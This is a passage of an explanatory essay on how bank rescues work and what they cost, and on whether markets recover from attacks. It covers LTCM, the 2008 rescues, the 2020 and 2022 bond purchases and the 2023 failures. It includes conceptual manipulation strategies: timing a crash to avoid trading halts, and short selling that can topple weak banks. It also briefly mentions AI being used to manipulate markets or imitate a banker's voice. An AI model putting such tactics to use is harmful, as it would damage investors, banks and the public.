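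Now suppose the attacker alters thousands of accounts over a month before anyone notices. The last reliable copy of the records is a month old, and to update it, the bank must work through every payment since then and decide which ones were genuine. Other banks' records can confirm payments to and from their customers, but not transfers between two accounts at the damaged bank. Detection may take longer than a month, since Eisenbach and colleagues cite evidence that financial firms took more than half a year on average to discover a breach. They also warned that restoring the records would be "an unprecedented task", according to ProgramBusiness' *New York Fed Paper Warns a Cyberattack on Banks Could Cause Major* (2020).

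The Bank of England's committee wants firms to be able to restore critical data from immutable back-ups, which nobody can alter once they are made. These work well against an attacker who deletes or locks a bank's data, but less well against one who corrupts it slowly, because a back-up made after the first false entry includes it.

The usual remedies for a run also depend on accurate records. A central bank can lend a bank cash, but it can't judge whether the bank is sound without knowing what it owns and owes. A deposit insurer needs to know how much each person had in the bank. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that authorities might have to declare a bank holiday, closing banks while engineers restore their systems. People and companies would then be unable to use their money, even to pay wages, until the repairs were finished.

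## Bank rescues: how they work and what they cost

A bank holiday gives engineers time to repair a bank's records but doesn't give the bank any money. When a bank can't pay its depositors, somebody has to lend it cash, cover its losses or close it. Which of these will work depends on whether the bank is only short of cash or owes more than its assets are worth.

The invented bank from the first section had $90 million in loans, $10 million in cash and $92 million in deposits. When depositors wanted $40 million at once, it was $30 million short. A $30 million loan would have covered the shortfall, and the bank could have repaid it as its borrowers repaid their own loans.

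Now suppose nobody is withdrawing money, but defaults have cut the value of the loans to $75 million. The bank has $85 million and owes $92 million. If it borrowed $30 million, it would have $115 million and owe $122 million, so it would still be $7 million short. The bank is insolvent, and someone has to bear that loss.

### Six ways to deal with a failing bank

**Deposit insurance** is a promise to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. It discourages runs and protects depositors when the bank's assets are worth less than it owes. Other banks usually bear the cost through the premiums they pay into the insurance fund.

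**A lender of last resort** deals with a shortage of cash. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the British journalist Walter Bagehot argued that a central bank in a panic should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good collateral (property the lender can keep if the borrower doesn't repay). Lending freely reassures depositors that they don't need to rush to withdraw their money, and the high rate discourages banks that don't need the loans. Modern versions of the rule also require the borrower to be solvent. In the example, the central bank might lend $30 million against $40 million of loans, so it would lose money only if the bank failed and those loans lost more than a quarter of their value.

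It is hard to tell during a panic whether a bank is solvent, because the value of its loans may depend on whether the rescue works. Banks may also be afraid to borrow from the central bank in case depositors take it as a sign of trouble. In the speech *Lessons from 1763*, the Dutch central banker Maijoor urged supervisors to make clear that using the central bank's regular loans is routine. The 1763 crisis spread from Amsterdam to Hamburg and Berlin when there was no lender of last resort.

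**Market purchases** are useful when so many investors want to sell an asset that dealers can't buy it all. The central bank buys some of it, which also gives cash to pension funds and other sellers that can't normally borrow from a central bank. The central bank may make a profit if the asset is cheap only because sellers are in a hurry, but it can lose money if the asset is really worth less than before.

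**Guarantees** are government promises to pay a bank's creditors if the bank can't. They cost little if creditors believe them and the bank is sound, but if the bank is insolvent, the government has taken on its losses. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas, 2024) estimated that loan guarantees during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly for loans to businesses, exposed rich countries' governments to more than $4 trillion of possible losses and cost them $330 billion, about 8% of the amount at risk.

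**Injections of capital**, in which the government buys new shares in the bank, deal with a shortage of value. In the example, $7 million would make the bank's assets equal to its debts, and $15 million would restore its original $8 million of capital. The old shareholders end up with a small part of the bank or nothing. Depositors and bondholders, who would otherwise have lost money, lose nothing.

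**Winding up a bank with losses for its creditors** requires no public money. Suppose $60 million of the $92 million in deposits is insured and paid first. That leaves $25 million for the other $32 million of deposits, or about 78 cents on the dollar. Another version, a bail-in, turns some of a bank's debt into shares so that it can stay open. Uninsured depositors at other banks may then withdraw their money before the same thing happens to them.

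### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose experts included two Nobel laureates. It looked for similar securities with slightly different prices and bet that the prices would converge. The profit on each dollar invested was small, so the fund borrowed heavily. According to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, a history on a Federal Reserve website, the fund had about $30 of debt for every $1 of capital at the end of 1997. At that ratio, a fall of just over 3% in the value of its holdings would have wiped out its capital.

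In August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on its debt. Investors rushed into the safest securities, the price differences widened, and LTCM lost 44% of its value in a month. On September 18, the fund contacted the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Officials there feared that if all the fund's trading partners tried to close their contracts at once, the resulting sales could damage the economy.

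The New York Fed brought the fund's main creditors together on September 22, but they couldn't agree on how much each should pay. The next day, a group led by the investor Warren Buffett offered $250 million for the partners' stakes and $3.75 billion in new capital. The offer lapsed at 12:30 p.m., reportedly for legal reasons. By about 6 p.m., 14 banks and brokers had agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90% of the fund.

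The rescuers had recovered their money by the end of 1999, and the Fed lent nothing. The fund's partners and other investors lost heavily because they kept only 10% of a fund that had already lost most of its value.

The rescue worked partly because the main creditors were few enough to meet in one room and had a lot to lose from a collapse. It also gave the fund capital and time to sell its holdings gradually. A crisis involving thousands of lenders would be much harder to settle in five days.

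### The American rescues of 2008

Ten years later, falling house prices left many American financial firms short of cash and capital. In March 2008 the Fed lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy the investment bank Bear Stearns. On September 7 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed about half the country's mortgages. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15 without a rescue. The next day, the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for almost 80% of the company.

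The Treasury then asked Congress for $700 billion. On September 29 the House of Representatives rejected the plan, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8%. Congress passed a revised version on October 3, creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. The Treasury used the first $125 billion to buy shares in nine large banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, raised its limit from $100,000 to $250,000 and guaranteed new bank debt.

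The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2024) published the final accounts for TARP after the Treasury's last investment was repaid in 2023. This table leaves out one very small program.

| TARP program | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for banks | $205 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
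| AIG | $68 billion | Loss of $15 billion |
| Car industry | $80 billion | Loss of $12 billion |
| Investment partnerships | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| Help for mortgage borrowers | $31 billion | Loss of $31 billion |
| Total | $444 billion | Loss of $31 billion |

The government made money on the banks but lost money on AIG, the carmakers and mortgage help for homeowners, which was mostly grants.

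### Why a repaid rescue still has a cost

Lucas (2019) argues in *The financial crisis bailouts* that these accounts understate what taxpayers gave because they omit outcomes that were possible but did not occur.

Suppose a government puts $100 million into a shaky bank, with an 80% chance of getting back $110 million and a 20% chance of getting back only $20 million. On average it will get back $92 million, so the rescue costs $8 million even though the most likely result is a profit of $10 million. A private investor would pay less than $92 million for the same stake, because the money arrives later and the losses would come in a deep recession, when they hurt most. If the investor would pay $85 million, the fair-value cost of the rescue is $15 million.

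Using this method, Lucas put the cost of the 2008 rescues at $498 billion. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for $311 billion, TARP for $90 billion, and underpriced government mortgage insurance for $60 billion. The Fed's emergency lending put trillions of dollars at risk but cost only $21 billion, because much of it was short-term and backed by plenty of collateral. The journal version, *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas 2019), gives the total as about 3.5% of American GDP in 2009.

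By September 2018, the news organization ProPublica had reported a $97 billion profit on TARP, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by adding up payments and receipts. Lucas calculated a cost of $401 billion for the same rescues. The figures differ because Lucas measured how much the help was worth when the government gave it, rather than how much money came back. Lucas's figure is more useful for judging a rescue in advance, but it depends on models because there were few private buyers at the time whose prices could serve as a guide.

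The largest direct gains at the time of the rescues went to creditors without collateral, especially those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Most shareholders of the rescued firms lost nearly everything. Lucas notes that shareholders benefit before a rescue, because lenders who expect one charge the firm less interest.

### Buying bonds in 2020 and 2022

In March 2020, investors wanted cash so badly that they sold even American government bonds, usually the safest investment in a crisis. The yield on 10-year bonds rose from 0.54% on March 9 to 1.18% on March 18 as their price fell. Hedge funds that had borrowed heavily were among the sellers, and dealers couldn't buy all the bonds on offer.

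On March 15, 2020, the Fed announced that it would buy at least $500 billion of government bonds and $200 billion of mortgage bonds. That wasn't enough, and on March 23 it said it would buy as much as needed. It had bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds by mid-April, and the bond market calmed down. Share prices hit their lowest point on March 23. The S&P 500 had fallen 34% in less than five weeks, and it recovered fully by August.

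The Fed also promised to buy companies' bonds, through programs that could have reached $750 billion. Companies found it easier to borrow almost at once, months before the Fed had bought much, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion. Most of the effect came from investors believing the promise rather than from the purchases. But Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion in the same week, so the recovery wasn't due to the Fed alone.

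The Bank of England faced a smaller version of the problem in September 2022. The British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the price of its bonds, called gilts, fell sharply. Many pension funds had invested in gilts with borrowed money, and margin calls forced them to sell, which lowered the price further.

On September 28, 2022, five days after the tax announcement, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day for 13 days. The yield on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion, less than a third of the £65 billion it had first offered. It stopped on October 14 as planned, which forced pension funds to find more cash quickly. By January 2023 it had sold all the gilts for a profit of about £3.8 billion, but pension funds that had sold at the bottom did not get their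 losses back.

The Fed's purchases ended less well. It kept buying bonds for two years to support the economy, and when interest rates rose in 2022, it began paying banks more interest than it earned on the bonds. Its accumulated losses later passed $200 billion. Most of the losses came from the long stimulus program, not from the weeks when the bond market was in trouble, but the two cases suggest that buying briefly and then selling is much safer for a central bank.

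### Two weekends in March 2023

On the Sunday after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators also closed Signature Bank in New York and promised that depositors at both banks would get all their money, insured or not. Shareholders got no protection. The FDIC charged other banks the cost of covering the uninsured deposits, so taxpayers didn't pay directly.

The Fed also began offering banks loans of up to a year against government and mortgage bonds. It valued the bonds at what they would eventually repay, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond with a face value of $100 and a market price of $85. Lenders usually lend less than the collateral is worth. Lending under the program peaked at about $168 billion in early 2024, and banks repaid all of it.

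First Republic, a Californian bank with many uninsured depositors, was the exception. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there on March 16 to show their confidence, but it failed on May 1, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan. LTCM's rescuers had put in capital, but deposits are loans to the bank, so they could not make up for the value that First Republic's large, low-rate mortgages had lost when interest rates rose.

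In Switzerland, Credit Suisse had been losing customers for months. Its share price fell by nearly 25% on March 15, after its biggest shareholder said it would not provide more capital. Four days later, on a Sunday, the authorities announced that its rival UBS would buy it. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) reports that the Swiss central bank lent 168 billion francs (about $185 billion), roughly a fifth of the country's GDP. The government also guaranteed 9 billion francs of possible losses.

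UBS ended the guarantee that August without having used it, and the central bank got its money back. The regulator canceled about 16 billion francs' worth of special bonds, so their owners lost everything. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders do, received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares. In October 2025, more than two years after the weekend rescue, a Swiss court ruled that canceling the bonds had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

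### Bank failures in 2026

On November 27, 2026, regulators closed Indiana-based United Fidelity Bank, the seventh American bank to fail that year, according to *Federal regulators close Indiana's United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure* (Duster, 2026). First Citizens Bank took over all its deposits and assets, and United Fidelity's 22 branches were due to reopen under the new name by the following Monday.

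United Fidelity Bank had $5.9 billion in assets, and the FDIC expected its failure to cost the insurance fund $1.83 billion, according to Associated Press' *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024* (2026). The expected loss was about 31% of the bank's assets, compared with roughly 8% for Silicon Valley Bank. Such a large loss suggests that the bank's assets were worth less than it owed, and not just that it had run short of cash.

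The same month, Ueno Bank's failure in Paraguay led to payments of $644 million to 1.8 million depositors, more than a quarter of the country's population. *Paraguay Central Bank Pays $644M to Ueno Depositors* (Daly, 2026) reported that the payments strained the deposit insurance system, although they averaged only about $360. In Bangladesh, the finance minister assured parliament in July that depositors at troubled banks would get their money back with interest (BSS, *Depositors of troubled banks will get back money with interest*, 2026).

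### What banking crises cost

The public cost of a rescue is usually much smaller than the cost of the crisis around it. The database by Laeven and Valencia, economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covers 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including a few borderline cases. A crisis normally counts only if banks are in serious distress and the government intervenes on a large scale, such as by nationalizing important banks or guaranteeing their debts.

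| Typical (median) crisis | Rich countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on rescuing banks | 6.7% of GDP | 7.5% of GDP |
| Lost output over four years | 31.75% of a year's GDP | 10.8% of a year's GDP |
| Share of loans in trouble at the peak | 11% | 30% |

Lost output is the gap between what a country produced and what it would have produced if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. If output is 5% below that trend in the first year, then 8%, 9% and 10% below it, the total is about 32% of a year's GDP. In rich countries the typical loss was nearly five times the public spending on banks. The spending figures don't subtract money that governments later recovered.

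Banks didn't cause all of these losses. Laeven and Valencia warn that other shocks may have hit the economy at the same time. In most of the crises they have added since their 2020 edition, the trouble began outside finance, often with the fall in oil prices after 2014. The trend used to measure the losses can also be too high if the years before the crisis were an unsustainable boom.

*The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009) covers a smaller group of severe crises, including those in Scandinavia and Japan around 1990 and in Asia in 1997. The price and debt figures here are adjusted for inflation.

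| Measure | Average change | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Down 55.9% | 3.4 years |
| House prices | Down 35.5% | 6 years |
| Output per person | Down 9.3% | 1.9 years |
| Unemployment rate | Up 7 percentage points | 4.8 years |
| Government debt | Up 86% | First 3 years |

Share prices that fall 55.9% have to rise 127% to recover. Government debt rose mainly because tax revenue fell and, in many cases, because governments spent money to fight the recession. Bank rescues were often a fairly small part of the increase. A government can therefore get back every dollar it puts into banks and still end up with far more debt.

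Unemployment can stay high long after output recovers. *After the Fall* (Reinhart, 2010) compares the decade after severe crises with the decade before. In the five rich countries in the sample, median unemployment was about 5 percentage points higher afterwards.

These averages don't predict what an attack would do, because both groups of researchers selected episodes that had already become serious. Crises that rescuers stopped early are mostly missing. Laeven and Valencia left out the American and Swiss failures of 2023, for example, because the response was too small to meet their definition. Swiss central bank lending reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under their 5% threshold. The averages do show how much could be lost if an attack on weak banks grew into a full crisis.

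### Iceland, Ireland and the limits of a state's money

By 2008, Iceland's three big banks had grown to around ten times the country's annual GDP, mostly by borrowing abroad. All three collapsed within a few days that October. They owed euros, pounds and dollars. Iceland's central bank couldn't create those currencies and held far too little foreign currency to act as lender of last resort.

Iceland's government moved the banks' domestic business into new banks and protected domestic deposits. Foreign creditors bore most of the losses. The currency lost about half its value, and the country borrowed from the IMF and restricted the movement of money abroad until 2017. Government debt rose from less than 30% of GDP to roughly 90% within four years. The crisis was still expensive, but letting creditors take the losses kept taxpayers from having to repay much of the banks' debt.

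On September 30, 2008, Ireland's government guaranteed nearly all the debts of its main banks, around €400 billion, more than twice the country's annual GDP. Officials thought the banks were mainly short of cash. But the banks had lent heavily to property developers, and as property prices fell, it became clear that their assets were also worth less than their debts.

The Irish government put about €64 billion into the banks. The budget deficit reached about 32% of GDP in 2010, and Ireland needed loans from the European Union and the IMF that year. Government debt rose from about 24% of GDP in 2007 to about 120% in 2012. The government later recovered much of the money it put into the two largest banks, but almost none of the roughly €35 billion it put into Anglo Irish Bank and a smaller lender.

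The Irish guarantee initially stopped a run but later left the government responsible for the banks' losses. In Lebanon, where a crisis began in 2019, the state was already too indebted to give a believable guarantee, and banks restricted withdrawals. Laeven and Valencia cite an estimate that losses in the financial system reached about $70 billion, more than three times the country's GDP in 2022.

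Larger countries have more room to borrow for a bank rescue, but they have been using it up. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that government debt was still rising relative to GDP around the world, leaving governments less able to respond to future shocks. Government bond yields in several rich countries were near their highest in two decades, so borrowing for a rescue would also cost more.

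### Legal limits in the United States

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it harder to rescue individual firms. The Fed can now make emergency loans to firms other than banks only through programs with broad eligibility, so it can no longer design a loan for one company, as it did for AIG. The Fed's own rules require at least five eligible firms. The Treasury secretary must approve each program, and insolvent firms can't take part.

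Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the FDIC now needs Congress's approval to repeat its 2008 guarantee of bank debt across the industry. The act also reduced TARP's limit from $700 billion to $475 billion, according to CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016), and the Treasury's power to make new TARP commitments ended in October 2010. If large banks needed public capital again, the Treasury would probably have to go back to Congress, which passed TARP 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

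Regulators have a different power for large financial firms that aren't banks. They can take over such a firm and wind it up, borrowing from the Treasury to keep essential operations going. The law requires them to recover any loss from the firm's creditors or the rest of the industry. Regulators have never tried this on a very large firm in a panic, so nobody knows how well it would work.

The Fed can still lend to sound banks against collateral and buy government bonds in any quantity. Regulators can also protect all the depositors of a failed bank if the Treasury secretary and large majorities of the Fed's and FDIC's boards agree that the danger to the financial system justifies it. They did so in 2023 within two days of closing Silicon Valley Bank.

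Congress can also relax the limits quickly. In March 2020 it gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to support Fed lending programs and temporarily allowed the FDIC to guarantee bank debt again. The limits therefore make help for a single failing firm slower and less certain, but they do much less to prevent a rescue of a whole market.

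## The argument that markets recover, premise by premise

Most flash crashes have reversed within minutes, and governments and central banks have usually stepped in when a crisis threatened a whole market. The resilience argument is that an attack on finance would therefore do little lasting harm. It has four premises, and the last is supposed to follow from the other three.

1. If a price falls although the asset is worth as much as before, the price comes back.
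2. Trading halts and canceled trades contain the damage within hours.
3. The authorities will support banks on whatever scale is needed.
4. The lasting harm is therefore small.

### Who holds it

In an online discussion of AI risks, one writer considered whether a single bug or virus could disable services that everybody relies on, such as the internet or the electricity grid. The writer thought this was a predictable problem that normal mechanisms would handle, especially as people already mistrust AI. A reader replied that somebody might use AI to manipulate stock markets, and doubted that existing mechanisms could easily prevent it. The reader did not claim to know about finance, but saw the 2010 flash crash as a sign that markets are fragile, and added that the rules adopted afterwards had failed to protect investors in August 2015.

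Either of them could have cited the 2010 crash, with the fall as evidence of fragility and the recovery over the next ten minutes as evidence of resilience.

People who know more about markets have made similar claims. Two weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt told Congress that capital markets, unlike human beings, "are capable of absorbing great shocks quickly", according to International Business Times' *Terrorism Hurts Markets, but How Much?* *The Impact of Terrorism on Financial Markets*, a study for the International Monetary Fund by Croitoru and Johnston (2005), found more cautiously that well-functioning markets generally absorbed the shock of terrorist attacks when the authorities acted promptly and effectively. If so, the first premise depends partly on the third.

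In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view of AI in general. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people and organizations mostly staying in control. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarizes their policy advice as making resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. But advising governments to build resilience doesn't imply that they already have it.

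### Markets after September 11, 2001

The best evidence for the resilience argument comes from the September 11 attacks, which damaged the financial system. The destruction of the World Trade Center cut power and communications in New York's financial district, and the New York Stock Exchange stayed closed until September 17. Some banks couldn't connect their backup systems to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. On the day of the attacks, the number of Fedwire payments fell by more than 40% and their value by a quarter, according to English in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*.

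The Fed announced that morning that it was open and ready to lend. It also kept paying banks for checks on time, even though aircraft were grounded and it couldn't deliver the checks to collect the money. This account comes from Neely, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (Neely 2001).

| Money supplied by the Fed | Average Wednesday that summer | September 12 | September 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
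| Loans to banks | $0.06 billion | $45.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Checks paid but not yet collected | $0.7 billion | $22.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Temporary purchases of securities | $27.3 billion | $61.0 billion | $39.6 billion |

Within a week, banks no longer needed most of the emergency loans. The Fed also cut its interest rate by half a percentage point just before the stock exchange reopened.

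Share prices fell anyway. The Dow lost 14.25% in the first five trading days after the reopening, its worst week in 61 years, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What's in Store for the Capital Markets and the Economy*. It took 40 trading days from the reopening to return to its earlier level. The S&P 500 took 19, according to Fisher Investments.

The economists Andrew Chen and Thomas Siems compared this recovery with those after 13 other attacks and military shocks since 1915. The Economist's *Whither equities?* (2005) reports that the Dow tended to recover faster as the century went on. The index took 795 trading days to recover after Germany invaded France in 1940, and 232 after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Chen and Siems credited better communications and wider participation in markets, along with a healthy financial system and a central bank that supplied cash quickly.

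Their explanation may be right, but the events also differed in size. The invasion of France was part of a world war that the Allies seemed to be losing, so investors may have been right to mark shares down for three years. The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people but destroyed only a tiny part of the American economy.

It is also hard to tell how much a shock has affected an index's level months later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dow drops and comebacks in perspective* lists ten earlier shocks, from Pearl Harbor to the Gulf War of 1991. Six months later the Dow was higher in six cases and lower in four. It had risen 25.1% after the Cuban missile crisis and fallen 10.7% after President Nixon resigned, but much else happened in between in both cases. Share prices had been falling for a year and a half before September 2001, and the decline resumed after the rebound. By October 2002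 the S&P 500 was nearly 30% below its level the day before the attacks.

Studies of larger samples have mixed results. Coventry University's *Terrorist attacks do not harm financial markets, global study suggests* describes an analysis of 10,576 attacks in 36 countries between 1996 and 2015, which found almost no effect on stock markets. This is not very surprising, because most terrorist attacks are too small to matter to a national economy. *The Impact of Terrorist Attacks in G7 Countries*, which looked at major attacks, found that some countries' markets had not recovered after 40 trading days. Attacks on individual companies also did more lasting damage. In a study of 75 such attacks, the target's shares lost an average of 0.83% of their value, or $401 million, in a day and had not recovered ten days later.

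Very few of these attackers were trying to damage the financial system, and none attacked the same market repeatedly until it stopped recovering.

### What a list of flash crashes leaves out

Prices recovered in nearly every flash crash from 2010 on, but this is weaker evidence for the first premise than it seems, because a flash crash is by definition a sudden fall that reverses.

Suppose prices fall 5% within ten minutes on 100 occasions. They recover within an hour on 60 and stay down on the other 40. Newspapers call the first group flash crashes and the second group corrections, crashes or bad days. Anyone who studies a list of flash crashes will find that prices recovered 100% of the time, although the true figure is 60%. If prices had recovered on only five of the 100 occasions, the list would be shorter, but its recovery rate would still be 100%.

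The premise can become circular in the same way. It applies only to price falls that were not caused by a change in underlying value, and people often infer that a fall was of this kind from the fact that the price recovered. If the price had stayed down, they would have looked for a reason and probably found one.

A fair test requires choosing the price falls before looking at what happened next. Clapham's study of 3,271 trading interruptions in Europe comes close, because the exchanges interrupted trading when a price reached a threshold, whether or not it later recovered. Falling prices did begin to recover, which supports the premise. The four market-wide halts of March 2020 also meet this standard, and the S&P 500 fell further after each one, but the pandemic gave investors a good reason to sell.

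Errors and hoaxes offer another test, because investigators can establish the cause without looking at the price. Prices recovered quickly after Citigroup's typing error and after the false report about Emulex. This is good evidence for a narrow version of the premise, that prices recover when everyone soon learns that nothing has happened. But the record of known hoaxes leaves out any that were never exposed, and those are the cases in which the price was least likely to recover.

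### How a low price can lower a company's value

The first premise assumes that an asset's value stays fixed while its price moves around it. In Goldstein and Guembel (2008), *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, a fall in the price can also lower the value, so the price may not return to its earlier level.

Here is their model with invented numbers. A company is considering a project that will gain $100 million if demand is strong and lose $60 million if it is weak. Both are equally likely, so the project is worth $20 million on average and the managers would normally go ahead. But they know there is an 80% chance that a large trader has found out what demand will be, so they watch the market for hints.

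The trader can buy or sell 1% of the company's shares in each of two rounds. In each round, somebody else randomly buys 1%, sells 1% or does nothing. The market maker and the managers see only the combined total.

A trader who knows that demand is strong will buy. If the total reveals a sale, the trader either knows that demand is weak (a 40% chance at the start) or knows nothing (20%). The first is twice as likely, so the managers now value the project at ⅔ × (−60) + ⅓ × 20, or about −$33 million, and cancel it.

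A trader who knows nothing can exploit this by selling short in both rounds.

| What happens | Chance | Project | Trader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total reveals the first sale | 6 in 9 | Canceled | $0 |
| Random buying hides the first sale but not the second | 2 in 9 | Canceled | $333,000 |
| Random buying hides both sales | 1 in 9 | Goes ahead | $133,000 |

In the first row, the price drops before the trader can sell at a good price. In the second, the trader sells 1% of the company at a price that values the project at $33.3 million. This is more than $20 million because investors expect further trading to expose a bad project in time. The managers then cancel the project, the shares lose value, and the trader buys them back for less.

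The trader gains about $89,000 on average. Selling in the first round instead of waiting also cuts the project's chance of going ahead from one in three to one in nine. That costs the company 2/9 × $20 million, or about $4.4 million on average, which is 50 times what the trader makes. Bargain hunters can't repair the damage, because once the managers have canceled a good project, the low price is correct.

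The trick works only for pushing the share price down, because a trader who bought shares and misled the managers into a bad project would reduce the value of those shares.

This can happen only if the price is still low when the managers decide and they lack better information of their own. A ten-minute crash would therefore not do this kind of harm. Goldstein and Guembel cite evidence that managers do learn from share prices, and they point out that a low price could have a similar effect by making it harder for a company to raise money. But the harm in their model is limited, because if relying on the share price made a company worse off on average, its managers would ignore it and the manipulation would stop working.

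### How a low share price can break a bank

Banks are more exposed than other companies because their creditors can withdraw their money at once. *Predatory Short Selling* (Brunnermeier and Oehmke, 2013) models a bank whose creditors start to withdraw if its debt is too large compared with its stock market value.

In their example, the bank's assets will eventually repay $100 million and it owes $68 million, so its shares are worth $32 million. The creditors tolerate debt of up to 70% of the total value of debt and shares, and the bank is at 68%.

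Now short sellers push the market value of the shares down to 24. At that price, the creditors will tolerate debt of only 56, since 56 is 70% of 56 + 24. The bank has to repay 12 immediately. If it gets 60 cents on the dollar for assets it sells in a hurry, it must sell assets worth 20 to raise the 12, and it loses 8. That loss reduces what the shares are really worth to 24, the same as their market value.

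| Shares after short selling | Cash the bank must raise | True value of the shares if assets sell at 60 cents | True value if assets sell at 75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28 million | $2.7 million | $30.2 million | $31.1 million |
| $24 million | $12 million | $24 million | $28 million |
| $20 million | $21.3 million | $17.8 million | $24.9 million |
| $16 million | $30.7 million | $11.6 million | $21.8 million |

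If the bank's assets sell at 60 cents, short sellers who push the shares down only to $28 million lose money, because the shares are still worth more than that. If they push the shares below $24 million, the forced sales do so much damage that the shares are worth less than their price, and selling more is profitable. The selling continues until the bank has sold everything for $60 million, which doesn't cover its debts, so a bank that could have repaid everyone fails. If the assets sell at 75 cents, short sellers lose money at every price and the shares recover.

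The bank's starting position matters just as much. If its debt is the same and its assets sell at 60 cents on the dollar, a bank whose assets will repay more than about $113 million is safe. Between $97 million and $113 million, it may survive or collapse, depending on whether short sellers expect each other to attack. Below $97 million, collapse is the only stable outcome. The first premise therefore holds for strong banks but is unreliable for weak ones.

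Brunnermeier and Oehmke also found that short sellers who coordinate can destroy a bank that might otherwise have survived. This makes it more worrying that simple trading programs can learn to coordinate without communicating. A large buyer who supports the share price helps the bank survive.

The model leaves out most kinds of help. Shareholders can't put in more money, creditors can't renegotiate, and there is no central bank. In the example, a $12 million loan from a central bank would have replaced the money creditors withdrew. The bank would have kept its assets, and its shares would have been worth $32 million again.

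It is also unclear how often this has happened. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Morgan Stanley all blamed short sellers for their troubles in 2008, and on September 19 the SEC banned short sales of 799 financial companies' shares. Later studies found that the ban made the market less liquid and did little to support the prices of most of the shares. The largest firms' shares did rise, but Congress was working on the $700 billion rescue at about the same time.

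### Prices that stayed down for decades

The Dow fell by 89% between September 1929 and July 1932, and did not return to its 1929 peak until November 1954. The Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, reached a peak at the end of 1989 that it did not pass until February 2024. (Investors who reinvested their dividends recovered their money sooner.)

Neither case contradicts the first premise, because shares had been far too expensive in both countries. Underlying value explained much of the fall, and in the United States the Depression then reduced that value further. But an attacker could choose a market that is already overpriced. Suppose a share costs $100 but is worth $70. A false report lowers its price to $90, and investors begin to look closely at the company for the first time in years. The price may keep falling to $70 even after the company refutes the report.

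In that case the attacker changed little except the date, since investors would probably have noticed the overpricing eventually. The date can still matter a lot if many investors have borrowed to invest or the banks are weak at the time. In November 2026, the Bank of England listed high valuations of risky assets and heavy borrowing by hedge funds among the financial system's weaknesses.

### Halts against an attacker who can wait

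The second premise has another weakness besides the gaps described earlier, such as falls too gradual to trigger a pause. Exchanges designed their halts mainly for accidents and panics, rather than for manipulators who can choose when to act.

An attacker can time a crash to avoid a trading halt. The American rules for halting trading are looser near the end of the day, so a fall of 12% at 3:40 p.m. would leave the market open. Brokers and lenders often use closing prices to decide who must put up more cash, so a false price at 4:00 p.m. can force real sales the next morning. Canceling trades helps only if the prices were obviously wrong, and it does nothing for people who sold elsewhere because of those prices.

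Repeating the attack could make it weaker or stronger. Buyers who have seen several false alarms will be quicker to assume the next price fall is another one. In the earlier example, buying a $100 share at $92 made sense if the chance of real bad news was below 53%, and after nine hoaxes in a row most investors would put that chance much lower. The attacker would have to keep changing its methods, or mix real damage with the false reports.

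But investors may also decide that a market under regular attack is riskier. Suppose a share pays $5 a year indefinitely. Investors who want a 5% return will pay $100 for it. If the attacks make them want 5.5%, they will pay only about $91 (5 ÷ 0.055). The price then stays about 9% lower even if it recovers from each attack, and halting trading or canceling trades can't change that.

One attack may be enough to have this effect. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of the 9/11 Event* studied 33 national stock markets and found that 28 fell significantly after the 2001 attacks, while 10 had a lasting increase in risk. Nobody has a good estimate of how much such fears lower prices. One market analyst told Reuters that the threat of terrorism was lowering American share prices by 5%, reasoning that the true figure was between zero and 10%.

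### Rescue on whatever scale is needed

The response to September 11 supports the third premise, but its success depended heavily on circumstances, and English writes that the good outcome "was not preordained". Six of the Fed's seven governors were traveling and out of reach that day. The seventh, Vice Chair Roger Ferguson, ran the response and resisted a proposal from elsewhere in government to close all the banks because he feared it would spread panic. When computer links failed, bankers telephoned the New York Fed, often on their own cell phones, and staff there entered the payments by hand.

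Even then, firms that traded government bonds didn't know which of their trades had gone through, and sorting out the records took weeks. Lacker's Federal Reserve paper also mentions lost settlement instructions. But information that the attack destroyed in one place often survived in another, and nobody had falsified it. The Fed's staff could trust a banker on the telephone to say what the bank owed. If someone had secretly altered the bank's accounts, the banker might have given the wrong figure in good faith. An attacker who could imitate the banker's voice with AI might have used the emergency procedure to steal money.

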